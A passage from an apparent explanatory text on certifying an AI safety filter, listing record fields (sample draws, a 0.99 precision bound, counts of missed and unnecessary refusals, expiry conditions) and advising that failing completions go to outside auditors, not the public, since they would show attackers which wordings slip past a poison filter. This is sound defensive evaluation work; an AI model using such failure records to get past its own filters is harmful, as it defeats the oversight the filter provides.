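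| Draws and failures | 895 draws per request, no failures, number of draws fixed in advance |
| Bound | Precision of at least 0.99, from the zero-failure formula |
| Confidence | 97.5% for all 200 certificates together |
| Breakdown | Missed and unnecessary refusals counted separately, for each language and topic |
| Intended use | Expected requests per day, the assumed B and the evidence for it, the safeguards behind the filter |
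| Expiry | The changes to the model, settings or users that require a new test |

The example completions may be the most useful entry for a reader who isn't a statistician, because anyone can read twenty of them and judge whether real people write like that. The record should also include failing completions. For a poison filter, the company shouldn't publish these, because they would show attackers which wordings work, but it can give them to an outside auditor.
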